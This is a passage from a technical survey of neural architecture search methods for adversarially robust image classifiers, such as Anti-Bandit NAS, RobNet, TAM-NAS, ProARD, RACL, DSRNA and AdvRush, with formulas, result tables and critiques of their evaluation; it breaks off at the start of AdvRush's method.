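*Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combined single-step attacks with very short training. Its search space has six different cells with ten edges each, and each edge takes one of nine operations, which gives 9<sup>60</sup> possible networks. The operations include the usual convolutions and pooling, a Gabor filter (a convolution constrained to a wave-like pattern) and a denoising block that averages similar features across the image.

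In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards and must balance trying new ones against repeating good ones. Here each operation on each edge is an option, and the reward is validation accuracy. For every operation, the algorithm stores a performance estimate *m* and the number of times *n* it has tried the operation. From these it computes a lower and an upper confidence bound:

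$$m \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n}}$$

where *N* is the total number of samples so far. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample one operation for every edge, favouring those with a low lower bound. These are operations that have performed badly or that the search has seldom tried.
2. Train the resulting network for one epoch with random-start FGSM, and measure its accuracy *a* on validation data.
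3. Update the estimate of every operation in that network to 0.3*m* + 0.7*a*.
4. After three samples per remaining operation, remove from each edge the operation with the lowest upper bound.
5. Repeat until one operation is left on each edge.

The two rules here are nearly the reverse of an ordinary bandit algorithm, which picks the option with the highest upper bound. Chen and colleagues argue that the best operation early in training is often not the best in the end, but that the worst usually stays bad. They also note that operations with weights need time to learn, while pooling and skip connections work immediately. Sampling low-scoring operations more often gives those with weights more training before the search removes anything.

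The first round takes 27 samples, the next 24, and so on down to 6, for a total of 132 training epochs. On CIFAR-10, the search took 1.94 hours on one GPU, or 0.08 GPU-days.

The bounds are only a rough guide to how well each operation performs. After the first 27 samples, the term added to *m* is 1.48 for an operation tried three times and 1.28 for one tried four times. If accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, as the standard bandit formula assumes, the extra trial lowers the second operation's score by as much as a drop of 20 percentage points in accuracy would. Chance differences in the number of trials can therefore outweigh real differences in performance. Each accuracy is also measured on a whole network and credited equally to all 60 of its operations.

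Chen and colleagues trained the final networks for 200 epochs with PGD-7 and tested them with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 45.9 | 87.30% | 50.00% | 45.80% |
| Ordinary bandit search, with removal | 8.5 | 89.54% | 54.55% | 45.33% |
| Anti-Bandit, 6 cells | 2.9 | 87.16% | 50.00% | 45.90% |
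| Anti-Bandit, 6 wider cells | 12.5 | 87.31% | 51.24% | 45.79% |
| Anti-Bandit, 10 cells | 5.2 | 90.64% | 58.74% | 50.51% |

The ten-cell network beats the wide residual network by 8.7 points under PGD-7 but by only 4.7 under PGD-20, so the shorter attack makes the gain look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues state that these are their best results, and that the results are unstable and take several trials to reproduce. The comparison does not include a randomly chosen network from the same search space, so it does not show how much of the accuracy comes from the search and how much from the available operations. The search takes little compute, but the evidence that it ranks operations correctly is weak.

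### Stored adversarial examples

A search can avoid attacking its candidates by reusing adversarial examples made on other networks. In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues (2021) attacked four hand-designed networks (DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet and VGG-16) before their search began and kept the 9,791 examples that succeeded. About two-thirds came from attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, and the rest from attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. An evolutionary algorithm then looked for architectures that needed little computation and had high accuracy on both clean images and the stored examples. They gave each candidate 25 epochs of standard training, and the search took about 9.5 GPU-days.

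Most of the reduction in computation comes from skipping adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 25 epochs of standard training take up to 1.25 million forward-backward passes, and PGD-20 on 10,000 images would add 200,000. Testing on the stored set replaces those 200,000 with fewer than 10,000 forward passes.

What the stored examples measure is transfer, the extent to which an attack designed for one network also fools another. Let θ be the candidate's weights and δ<sub>s</sub> a perturbation made on another network. If δ<sub>s</sub> lies within the budget, then

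$$L(\theta, x+\delta_s, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The right-hand side is the worst case that defines robustness, and a stored perturbation would reach it only by chance. A candidate that resembles the attacked networks will probably share more of their weaknesses, so the gap between the two sides will vary across candidates and could distort their ranking. The search may therefore favor candidates that differ from DenseNet or VGG-16 over candidates that are robust.

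Chen and colleagues' comparison shows how far the two can diverge. Their table, which takes some figures from earlier papers, gives accuracy under PGD-7 when the attacker uses the network itself and when the attacker uses a separately trained copy:

| Network | Attack made on the network itself | Attack made on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| NASNet | 50.1% | 75.0% |
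| Anti-Bandit, 6 cells | 50.0% | 76.1% |

All three are equally robust in the first column, but if they were ranked by transferred attacks, the first and last would be 12 points apart.

Geraeinejad and colleagues also tested their results with direct attacks. They compared two networks of about 3 million parameters, one from their search and one from a search that ignored robustness. Under a weak PGD attack, the network from their search scored 56.56% and the other 50.96%. The stored examples thus provided some useful information about robustness to small perturbations after standard training. The experiment does not cover adversarially trained networks, whose robustness ranking can be very different.

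### Estimating some attacks from others

*Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces WsrNAS, which runs real attacks on the current candidate but only at some budgets. It searches for an architecture that resists attacks across a wide range of budgets, up to 0.25 (64/255). Testing at every budget would take a lot of computation because the search attacks its validation images after each epoch of training. Attacks therefore take up a larger share of the computation than in a full measurement, where their share is small.

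Two small networks reduce the computation. A noise estimator takes an image, its real perturbations at three budgets, and a target budget, and produces a perturbation for that target. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and real perturbations, and the search keeps refreshing its training examples because the supernet's weaknesses change. A loss estimator then predicts the loss on clean images and at each budget from a description of the architecture alone. The search can follow this predictor's gradient to adjust the architecture, which takes much less computation than running the supernet on every set of attacked images.

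With six budgets, one round of the search takes 1,953 seconds if it runs every attack, and about 1,252 seconds, or 36% less, if it runs three attacks and uses both estimators. Adversarial training with PGD-7 takes 611 of those seconds in either case. Each further budget adds about 0.08 GPU-days to the search with the estimators and 0.48 without them.

The estimated attacks are weaker than real ones. Across seven test networks, real attacks lowered average accuracy from 73.0% to 38.7%, while the best estimator's attacks lowered it to 43.6%. Averaging the real perturbations at neighbouring budgets lowered it only to 67.4%, so the perturbation for one budget is not simply an average of those for other budgets.

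Replacing some real attacks with estimated ones during the search has little effect on the robustness of the final architecture. Cheng and colleagues retrained the networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that trades clean accuracy against stability under attack, and averaged robust accuracy over four perturbation budgets. The search with six real attacks found a network that scored 22.9%. Using three real and three estimated attacks gave 22.4%. Using three real and eight estimated attacks gave 24.2%, and that search still took less time than the one with six real attacks. Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because the training settings matter more. In a separate comparison, retuning them raised one unchanged architecture from 24.8% to 27.9%. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that at a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, their networks can be one or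 two points worse than the best existing ones.

### Smaller images and other datasets

The computation in a convolution scales with the number of pixels, so 16 × 16 images need a quarter of the computation of 32 × 32 images. Searching on an easy dataset and deploying the architecture on a hard one can save far more. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at the usual 224 × 224 resolution one epoch covers over a thousand times as many pixels as an epoch on CIFAR-10.

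The NAS-Bench-201 cells rank similarly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. This is the broadest evidence that rankings carry over between datasets, and Wu and colleagues take it as encouragement to search on small ones. As with the other correlations in this search space, much of the agreement probably comes from the many poor cells. The datasets also don't differ greatly in scale. ImageNet16-120 has three times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but each has a quarter of the pixels, so an epoch on it takes slightly less compute.

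Image size also affects the strength of an attack. Under the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, a fixed budget has more effect when there are more inputs, so 8/255 is a weaker attack on a small image than on a large one, other things being equal. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues started from a budget of 0.015 on ImageNet, half the smallest budget they tested on CIFAR-10.

The WsrNAS search used only CIFAR-10, and the resulting network was then retrained on ImageNet alongside RACL and AdvRush, networks from two other robustness-aware searches. Average robust accuracy on ImageNet was 9.0% for the WsrNAS network, 8.5% for RACL and 4.1% for AdvRush. The order was the same on CIFAR-10 after PGD-7 training (24.8%, 23.4% and 21.7%), but the order of three networks would match by chance one time in six. After TRADES training on CIFAR-10, AdvRush was slightly ahead of RACL. At the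 smallest attack budget on ImageNet, the WsrNAS network scored 31.0% and the hand-designed ResNet-50 scored 30.3%, so the searched architecture kept a slight advantage on the new dataset.

### Fewer cells and channels

A search can also use a smaller network around each cell. The computation in a standard convolution grows with the product of its input and output channels, so using a third as many of each cuts it to a ninth. Chen and colleagues searched with 16 initial channels and trained the final CIFAR-10 networks with 48. Removing cells saves computation roughly in proportion to the number removed.

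Testing cells in a small network assumes that the best cell there is also the best in a large one. This assumption is most likely to fail because of limited capacity, since a good cell could do badly in a reduced test only because the surrounding network is too small for PGD training. The gain from enlarging a network also depends on whether channels or cells are added. In Chen and colleagues' results, adding channels left PGD-20 accuracy almost unchanged (45.90% and 45.79%), while going from six cells to ten raised it to 50.51%. Their warning about unstable results applies here too.

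Shrinking the network may also hide catastrophic overfitting. Wider networks seem to collapse sooner, so a narrow version may train safely with FGSM during the search while the full-width version collapses under the same training. Chen and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by switching to PGD-7 for the final networks.

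## One shared network trained under attack

Training every candidate from random weights repeats a lot of work, because all the networks learn similar features from the same images. A search can avoid most of this by training a single supernet and treating each candidate as a sub-network. Each sub-network uses a selection of the supernet's operations and keeps their trained weights. Guo and colleagues trained such a supernet under attack and used it to find the RobNets, a family of networks for CIFAR-10.

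### How the RobNet search works

Each of the 14 edges in their cell has two binary numbers, which record whether it carries the convolution and whether it carries the identity connection. Setting all 28 numbers to 1 gives the supernet. Each node sums the outputs of the operations that lead to it, so switching off an operation removes one term from a sum and leaves the rest of the network working.

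Guo and colleagues repeat four steps for every batch of training images:

1. Set a random selection of the 28 numbers to 0, which leaves one sub-network.
2. Run PGD-7 against that sub-network to perturb the images.
3. Compute the sub-network's loss on the perturbed images and update the weights it uses.
4. Switch all the operations back on.

Each batch takes as much computation as ordinary PGD-7 training of one sub-network, no matter how many candidates the space contains. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the wider field, notes that sampling one candidate at a time also saves memory and matches how the search later uses the supernet. The random choice discourages operations from relying on one another and keeps the adversarial examples in training from being specific to one architecture.

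After training the supernet, Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 candidates at random, fine-tuned each for three epochs with adversarial training, and attacked it with PGD on validation images. Robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, although many candidates scored far lower.

The fine-tuning took 3,000 epochs in total. Training all 1,000 candidates for 200 epochs each, as the final networks were, would have taken 200,000, about 67 times as many. The actual difference is smaller because the supernet needs training too. The fine-tuning alone took as many epochs as fully training 15 networks. Training-free scores, such as the one in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025), are meant to avoid this work.

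### Why inherited weights understate robustness

A candidate that uses the supernet's weights without fine-tuning usually looks less robust than it could be. Let *J<sub>a</sub>*(*w*) be the average adversarial loss of candidate *a* with weights *w*. Separate training looks for the best weights for each candidate, whereas supernet training looks for one set, *W*, that gives a low average loss over all of them. The two are related by

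$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\min_{w} J_a(w)\big] \;\le\; \min_{W}\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[J_a(W)\big]$$

The two sides are equal only if one set of weights is best for every candidate, which is unlikely. A convolution may be a node's only input in one candidate and one of five inputs in another, yet the layers after that node have to process both sums with the same weights. Guo and colleagues similarly explain that supernet training is meant to make each architecture robust but also has to maintain the performance of all the others.

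The compromise probably does more harm in adversarial training than in standard training, because robust classification needs more capacity. Most candidates have also never trained on adversarial examples made against them. With batches of 128 images, for example, 200 epochs would give about 78,000 batches, enough to sample at most 0.03% of the 268 million cells. Fine-tuning lets the weights adapt to one candidate and to the attacks that work best on it. Guo and colleagues found that three epochs of fine-tuning raised robust accuracy considerably.

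### How weight sharing can misorder candidates

Weight sharing can change the ranking of candidates because some lose more robust accuracy than others. Suppose robust accuracy after full training has a standard deviation of 2 points across the candidates, and the loss from sharing has the same standard deviation and is independent of that accuracy. The signal-to-noise formula for short training runs, *r* = √(*S*/(1 + *S*)), then gives a correlation of 0.71. Among the best candidates, whose fully trained accuracies might have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, it gives 0.24.

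The loss could vary between candidates partly because identity connections have no weights, so a candidate that relies on them should lose less from sharing. It could also depend on how often the search samples similar candidates. If training kept each operation with a probability of one half, the average sub-network would have 14 of its 28 operations, and only about one batch in 11,000 would use 24 or more. The shared weights would then suit half-connected cells best, and very dense or very sparse cells would look worse than they are. Fine-tuning should reduce these differences, but it also favours candidates that adapt quickly.

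Guo and colleagues assume that a supernet preserves the ranking that architectures would have if each were trained separately. Bender and colleagues reported this in 2018 for networks trained without attacks, but Guo and colleagues do not test it for adversarial training. With NAS-RobBench-201, such a test would now take fairly little compute. Researchers could train one supernet on the NAS-Bench-201 space with PGD-7 and compare its ranking of the cells with the accuracies that Wu and colleagues measured after training each cell separately.

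### Rejecting candidates with the FSP distance

Guo and colleagues also searched a larger space, in which every cell in the network can be different. A network of 20 such cells would have more than 10<sup>168</sup> possible architectures. To avoid fine-tuning every candidate they sampled from this space, they first rejected those whose internal features changed too much under attack.

Their measure uses the flow-of-solution-procedure (FSP) matrix, which describes how a cell's output relates to its input. For cell *l* and image *x*, it is

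$$G_l(x)=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{s=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{w}F^{\text{in}}_{l,s,t}(x)\,F^{\text{out}}_{l,s,t}(x)^{\top}$$

Here *h* and *w* are the height and width of the feature maps, and *F*<sub>*l*,*s*,*t*</sub> is the list of channel values at one position. If the input has *m* channels and the output has *n*, the matrix has *m* × *n* entries. Each entry is the product of one input channel and one output channel, averaged over all positions, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places.

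The FSP distance compares this matrix for *N* clean images *x* and their attacked versions *x*′:

$$L_l^{\text{FSP}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\big\|G_l(x)-G_l(x')\big\|_2^2$$

For example, suppose a cell has one input channel, one output channel and two positions. If the input values are 1 and 2 and the output values are 3 and 1, the matrix has a single entry, (1×3 + 2×1)/2 = 2.5. If an attack leaves the input unchanged but changes the output values to 1 and 3, the entry becomes 3.5, and the squared distance between the two matrices is 1.

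To check whether FSP distance indicates robustness, Guo and colleagues sampled 50 architectures from the larger space and did not fine-tune them. For cells deep in the network, a larger FSP distance correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. Fifty architectures is a small sample. An estimated correlation of 0.5, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68.

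Guo and colleagues then sampled 300 architectures and averaged the FSP distance over the last ten cells of each. They rejected every architecture with an average above 0.006, which left 68. They fine-tuned these for three epochs each and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy, which they named RobNet-free. The filter reduced the fine-tuning from 900 epochs to 204.

The FSP distance has some weaknesses as a filter. It tracks the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which can be small even in a poor network. A network whose features ignore the image would have an FSP distance of zero. Choosing the winner by robust accuracy helps avoid such networks, but the filter may already have rejected better ones. The distance also depends on the scale of the features, so doubling a cell's input and output multiplies it by 16. A fixed threshold therefore makes sense only if the candidates' features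 have similar magnitudes, which shared weights and normalisation layers may ensure only roughly.

### How robust the RobNets are

Guo and colleagues trained all the networks below with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. They chose the small, medium and large RobNets from the space of repeated cells, using rules about connection density and convolution placement derived from the 1,000 candidates.

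| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.43% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-small | 4.41 | 78.05% | 48.07% |
| RobNet-medium | 5.66 | 78.33% | 48.96% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.79% | 52.57% |

RobNet-free is 5.1 points more robust than DenseNet-121, the most robust of the hand-designed networks, with fewer parameters and almost the same clean accuracy. The wide residual network has higher clean accuracy but is 5.7 points less robust. Both robustness gaps are about ten times the sampling error of a single accuracy measured on 10,000 images.

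The paper predates AutoAttack, but it includes other checks on PGD. The RobNets stayed ahead when Guo and colleagues increased the attack to 1,000 steps, though steps beyond 500 strengthened it little. RobNet-free kept 63.17% accuracy against perturbations made on a separately trained copy of itself. Attacking the network directly lowered its accuracy further, as expected if its gradients are informative.

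The advantage varies between datasets. Under PGD-100, RobNet-free beat ResNet-50 by 8.4 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but by only 1.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, RobNet-large scored 37.14% with 12.76 million parameters, and ResNet-152 scored 35.99% with 58.16 million.

It is less clear how much the selection process contributed. RobNet-free is 3.3 points more robust than RobNet-large, but Guo and colleagues drew it from a different search space and selected it differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the FSP filter. Fine-tuning 68 randomly chosen architectures from the same space would have been a better control. The 1,000 random candidates from the smaller space averaged 50.3% after only three epochs of fine-tuning, slightly above RobNet-large's final result. This suggests that the search space itself may account for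 much of the gain over hand-designed networks, although differences in the test images or attack strength could also explain the result.

### TAM-NAS: scoring without fine-tuning

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search*, searched for networks with about 2 million parameters or fewer, small enough for mobile devices. Their method, TAM-NAS, chooses one of 22 block types and one of ten channel settings for each layer. The supernet did not converge well when they varied both from the start, so they varied only the blocks for 500 epochs and then both for another 500.

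They sampled a new candidate every 20 epochs instead of every batch, so the supernet trained only about 50 candidates. This may also cause candidates to be ranked in the wrong order, since those similar to the most recent ones could have an advantage. Xie and colleagues sped up adversarial training with a method that confines most of the attack's computation to the network's first layer. At 2.5 minutes per epoch on one GPU, 1,000 epochs would take about 1.7 GPU-days.

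An evolutionary algorithm then evaluated about 1,000 candidates on clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and number of parameters. Every candidate used the supernet's weights without fine-tuning. The algorithm kept those that no other candidate matched or beat on all three measures, and Xie and colleagues trained each of these both from random weights and from the supernet's weights. Starting from random weights gave better results regardless of how they had trained the supernet. This is consistent with the RobNet experiment, which compared fine-tuning with no further training. Xie and colleagues conclude that the supernet is useful for finding an architecture but not for supplying its final weights.

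They also tested whether the supernet needs a strong attack. The table shows the most robust network found on CIFAR-10 after training from random weights, for supernets trained with different numbers of attack steps:

| Attack steps in supernet training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.18% | 31.01% |
| 2 | 76.54% | 31.83% |
| 1 | 73.19% | 29.35% |

Xie and colleagues report a 6.4% gain from using two attack steps instead of ten, but this is a relative increase at the much smaller budget of 2/255. At 8/255 the gain is 0.8 percentage points, which is too small to show that a weaker attack is better. The results suggest that a supernet can be trained with fewer attack steps, but they cover only the best network from each search, so they are not a test of the full ranking.

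Reducing the budget had a much larger effect. A supernet trained at 2/255 led to a network with only 8.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, but it would be expected if the final network was also trained at 2/255.

All of these networks have low accuracy under attack for their size. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the hand-designed MobileNetV2 reached 45.50% accuracy under PGD-100 with 2.30 million parameters. The TAM-NAS networks have about 1.7 million, so their smaller size probably explains only part of the difference. The training methods also differ.

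### REASON: a supernet without adversarial training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) present a search called REASON in *Robustness Enhancement of Neural Networks via Architecture Search with Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*. It takes its weights from Once-for-All, an existing supernet for ImageNet, and involves no adversarial training. Once-for-All's training starts with the largest sub-networks and gradually includes smaller ones. Gambella and colleagues describe RobNet as using Once-for-All too, but Guo and colleagues trained RobNet's supernet themselves, under attack.

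REASON measures robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a perturbation must be to change a network's answer. For each wrong class *j*, it divides the gap between the score of the predicted class *c* and that of *j* by the fastest rate at which the gap can close near the image:

$$\text{CLEVER}(x)=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

*L<sub>j</sub>* is the size of the largest gradient of the gap near *x*, measured for a per-pixel budget as the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the gap is 2 and *L<sub>j</sub>* is 100, no perturbation smaller than 0.02, or about 5/255, can close the gap. The score would be a guarantee if *L<sub>j</sub>* were exact, but CLEVER estimates it from gradients at sampled points and may miss a larger one nearby.

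The search begins with 150 random networks and adds 15 more in each of 60 rounds, for a total of 1,050. Small prediction models learn from the networks measured so far, and an evolutionary algorithm uses their predictions to choose the next 15.

Chen, Huang and colleagues found almost no difference under PGD between the network found with CLEVER, which scored 18.27%, and the one found with a measure that relied on an attack, which scored 18.05%. Both were well ahead of ResNet-50, at 8.67%. The researchers had expected CLEVER, which does not depend on any particular attack, to find networks that resist a wider range of them. Because the weights come from standard training, these rankings may not carry over to adversarial training, just as the PGD ranking in NAS-Bench-201 largely did not.

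### ProARD: using the shared weights directly

*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) trains a supernet whose sub-networks need no further training. These sub-networks, more than 10<sup>19</sup> in total, differ in width, depth and the number of channels inside each block. The goal is to supply networks for devices with different computing power without training one for each.

ProARD relies on distillation, in which a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher is the largest sub-network and trains first, for 300 epochs under attack. The students then minimise

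$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),T(x)\big)$$

*S* and *T* are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to each class. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets the weight on attacked images. The attack adjusts δ to push the student's probabilities as far as possible from the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. The teacher and students share weights, so training one also changes the others.

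Sampling students of all sizes from the start of training gave poor results, perhaps because small students pulled the shared weights away from values that suited large ones. Mousavi and colleagues instead varied only width for the first 120 epochs, width and depth for the next 120, and all three dimensions for the last 120. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of the most accurate ResNet student by 13 points and the robust accuracy of the most robust one by 14. For students based on MobileNet, the gains were 10 and 5 points. The RobNet supernet also used random sampling, but its candidates differed only in how each cell was connected, which may have made sharing weights easier.

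The best students roughly match networks trained separately by distillation, with PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset and network type | ProARD | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | 27.8% | 28.7% |

The ProARD networks have somewhat more parameters than the separately trained ones, so their small gains on CIFAR-10 are not evidence that sharing improves robustness. Mousavi and colleagues tested only FGSM and PGD-20. The main benefit of sharing is that it saves compute. They report that supplying networks for 50 devices takes one-sixtieth of the GPU-hours needed to train each one separately.

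To find the best student for a device, they measured the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 students and trained a small network to predict both from a description of the architecture. On 300 other students, its typical error in robust accuracy was 0.7 percentage points. If the errors for two students were independent, the error in the difference between them would be about one point, so the predictor cannot reliably rank students whose robust accuracies differ by less than that.

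Ranking errors matter less in ProARD than in RobNet or TAM-NAS because each student is deployed with the same weights used to score it, so the ranking does not have to hold after retraining. ProARD may still overlook an architecture that would have been better with its own weights, and Mousavi and colleagues do not compare the students' ranking with that of separately trained networks.

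## Gradient-based search with a robustness term

RobNet, TAM-NAS and ProARD train a supernet first and then score its sub-networks one at a time. DARTS combines these steps by giving every operation an adjustable strength and using gradient descent to find the strengths that lower the loss, so it never tests individual candidates. Researchers can make such a search account for robustness by adding a robustness measure to the loss, provided they can compute the measure's gradient.

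### The DARTS relaxation

In the usual DARTS space, each edge of a cell takes one of eight operations: a separable convolution of 3×3 or 5×5 pixels, a dilated version of either (which spreads its weights over a wider area), max pooling, average pooling, a skip connection, or zero. Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, and a choice among eight options cannot. DARTS therefore applies all eight operations on every edge and adds up their outputs:

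$$\bar o^{(i,j)}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o'}\exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\;o(x)$$

The α values are the architecture parameters. The fraction, called a softmax, turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. If one operation has α = 1 and the other seven have α = 0, its share is 0.28 and each of the others' is 0.10. As that operation's α grows, the mixture approaches that operation alone.

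A cell has 14 edges and therefore 112 architecture parameters. The search designs two cells, a normal cell that preserves the size of the feature maps and a reduction cell that halves their height and width, which makes 224 parameters in total. On CIFAR-10 it proceeds as follows:

1. Split the 50,000 training images into two halves.
2. Take a batch from the first half and update the weights *w* to lower the loss, leaving α fixed.
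3. Take a batch from the second half and update α to lower the loss, leaving *w* fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically for 50 epochs.
5. Keep the strongest operation on each edge and the two strongest edges into each node.

This produces two cells of eight operations each. Researchers then stack 20 cells into a larger network and train it from random weights.

### Where the robustness term enters

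The alternating updates approximate a two-level problem:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)+\gamma R\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

A robustness-aware search uses a penalty *R* that is larger for less robust architectures, which DARTS does not have. The coefficient γ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient of *R* with respect to α shows which operations to strengthen or weaken.

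Solving the inner problem exactly would require training the supernet to convergence after every change in α. The first-order version of DARTS uses the current weights instead, and the second-order version also estimates how one more training step would change them. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that these versions take 0.4 and 1 GPU-days, while *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) reports 1.5 and 4, so search times from different papers are only roughly comparable.

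Using the loss on attacked images as *R*, the obvious choice, requires much more computation. First-order DARTS needs one forward-backward pass for each update of *w* and one for each update of α. Using PGD-7 for both would raise the total from two passes to 16. Most of the terms below replace the attack with a quantity that takes less computation.

### Limiting how far the output can move

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. If a network's loss has Lipschitz constant Λ, a perturbation δ can raise the loss by at most Λ‖δ‖. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presented RACL, a search that limits an estimate of this constant.

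Each operation has its own constant. It is 0 for the zero operation, 1 for a skip connection or max pooling, and 1/√*S* for average pooling that moves *S* pixels at a time. For a convolution it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. An edge's constant is at most the weighted sum of its operations' constants. RACL combines these over the nodes *j* of every cell *k*:

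$$\Lambda \;\le\; C\prod_{k}\prod_{j}\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\Lambda_o$$

Here α is the weights of the operations, β is the weights of the incoming edges, and *C* covers the classifier and the loss function, which the search does not change.

Small differences between factors compound in the product. The search network has eight cells with four intermediate nodes each, which gives 32 factors. Suppose every node mixes a skip connection, whose constant is 1, with a convolution whose constant is 3. With equal weights, each factor is 2 and the product is about 4.3 billion. With a weight of 0.8 on the skip connection and 0.2 on the convolution, each factor is 1.4 and the product is about 47,000. Neither number guarantees anything useful about a network, but the search can still compare them and favor the weights that give the smaller product.

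The formula can also fail as a bound. A cell concatenates the outputs of its intermediate nodes, so one sensitive node makes the whole cell sensitive. If one node had a factor of 2 and another 0.1, the product would be 0.2, although the cell's constant could be 2. The product is better treated as a rough measure of sensitivity than as a bound.

RACL draws α and β from log-normal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The product of independent log-normal variables is also log-normal, and a sum of them is approximately so. The estimate of ln Λ therefore has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that the search can calculate. Dong and colleagues require Λ to stay below a limit Λ* with probability η:

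$$\ln\Lambda^*-\mu\;\ge\;\Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With η = 0.9 it equals 1.28, so the mean must lie at least 1.28 standard deviations below the limit. The constraint therefore penalises uncertainty about an operation as well as a high average constant. In practice, RACL replaces σ with σ² to make the constraint easier to optimise.

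DSRNA measures sensitivity on individual images. Let *f<sub>k</sub>* be the network's score for class *k* and *J<sub>k</sub>* the gradient of that score with respect to the image. For a per-pixel budget ε,

$$|f_k(x+\delta)-f_k(x)|\;\approx\;|J_k\cdot\delta|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|J_k\|_1$$

where ‖*J<sub>k</sub>*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The penalty is the average of this bound over classes and images. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues with gradients in place of weights, so it is accurate only where the network is nearly linear.

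DSRNA's other measure avoids that approximation. An image's certificate is the largest budget within which no attack can change the network's answer. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Hosseini and colleagues compute a lower bound. They bound each operation's output above and below with linear functions. For example, a rectified linear unit replaces negative inputs with zero, so if its input *x* lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0.75*x* and 0.75(*x* + 1). The search multiplies each operation's bounds by its architecture parameter and combines them through the network. The bounds loosen from layer to layer, but the result holds for every attack within the budget.

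On CIFAR-10, the network from the certified search had an average certificate of at least 0.0049, and the network from the Jacobian search 0.0048. Hosseini and colleagues calculated 0.0024 for RobNet-large. The two DSRNA networks have almost equal certificates even though only one search optimised for them, which suggests that the Jacobian norm is a reasonable substitute. All of these guarantees are weak, because even 0.0049 is only about 1.2/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255.

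### Penalising curvature

FGSM and the Jacobian bound assume the network is linear near each image, and input curvature measures how far it departs from that assumption. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) showed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved with respect to the image. They also penalised curvature directly while training the weights, and achieved robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of penalty when optimising the architecture parameters.

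The argument starts from a second-order approximation of the loss near an image:

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The vector *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of *H*, λ<sub>max</sub>, is the curvature in the most sharply upward-curving direction. A perturbation of Euclidean length *r* can therefore raise the loss by at most

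$$r\,\|g\|+\tfrac12\,r^2\lambda_{\max}$$

and it reaches this limit when the gradient points in the most curved direction. If two networks have the same clean loss and equally large gradients, the one with the smaller λ<sub>max</sub> has the smaller limit.

For a CIFAR-10 image, *H* has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries, too many to compute for every image. AdvRush avoids this in three steps:

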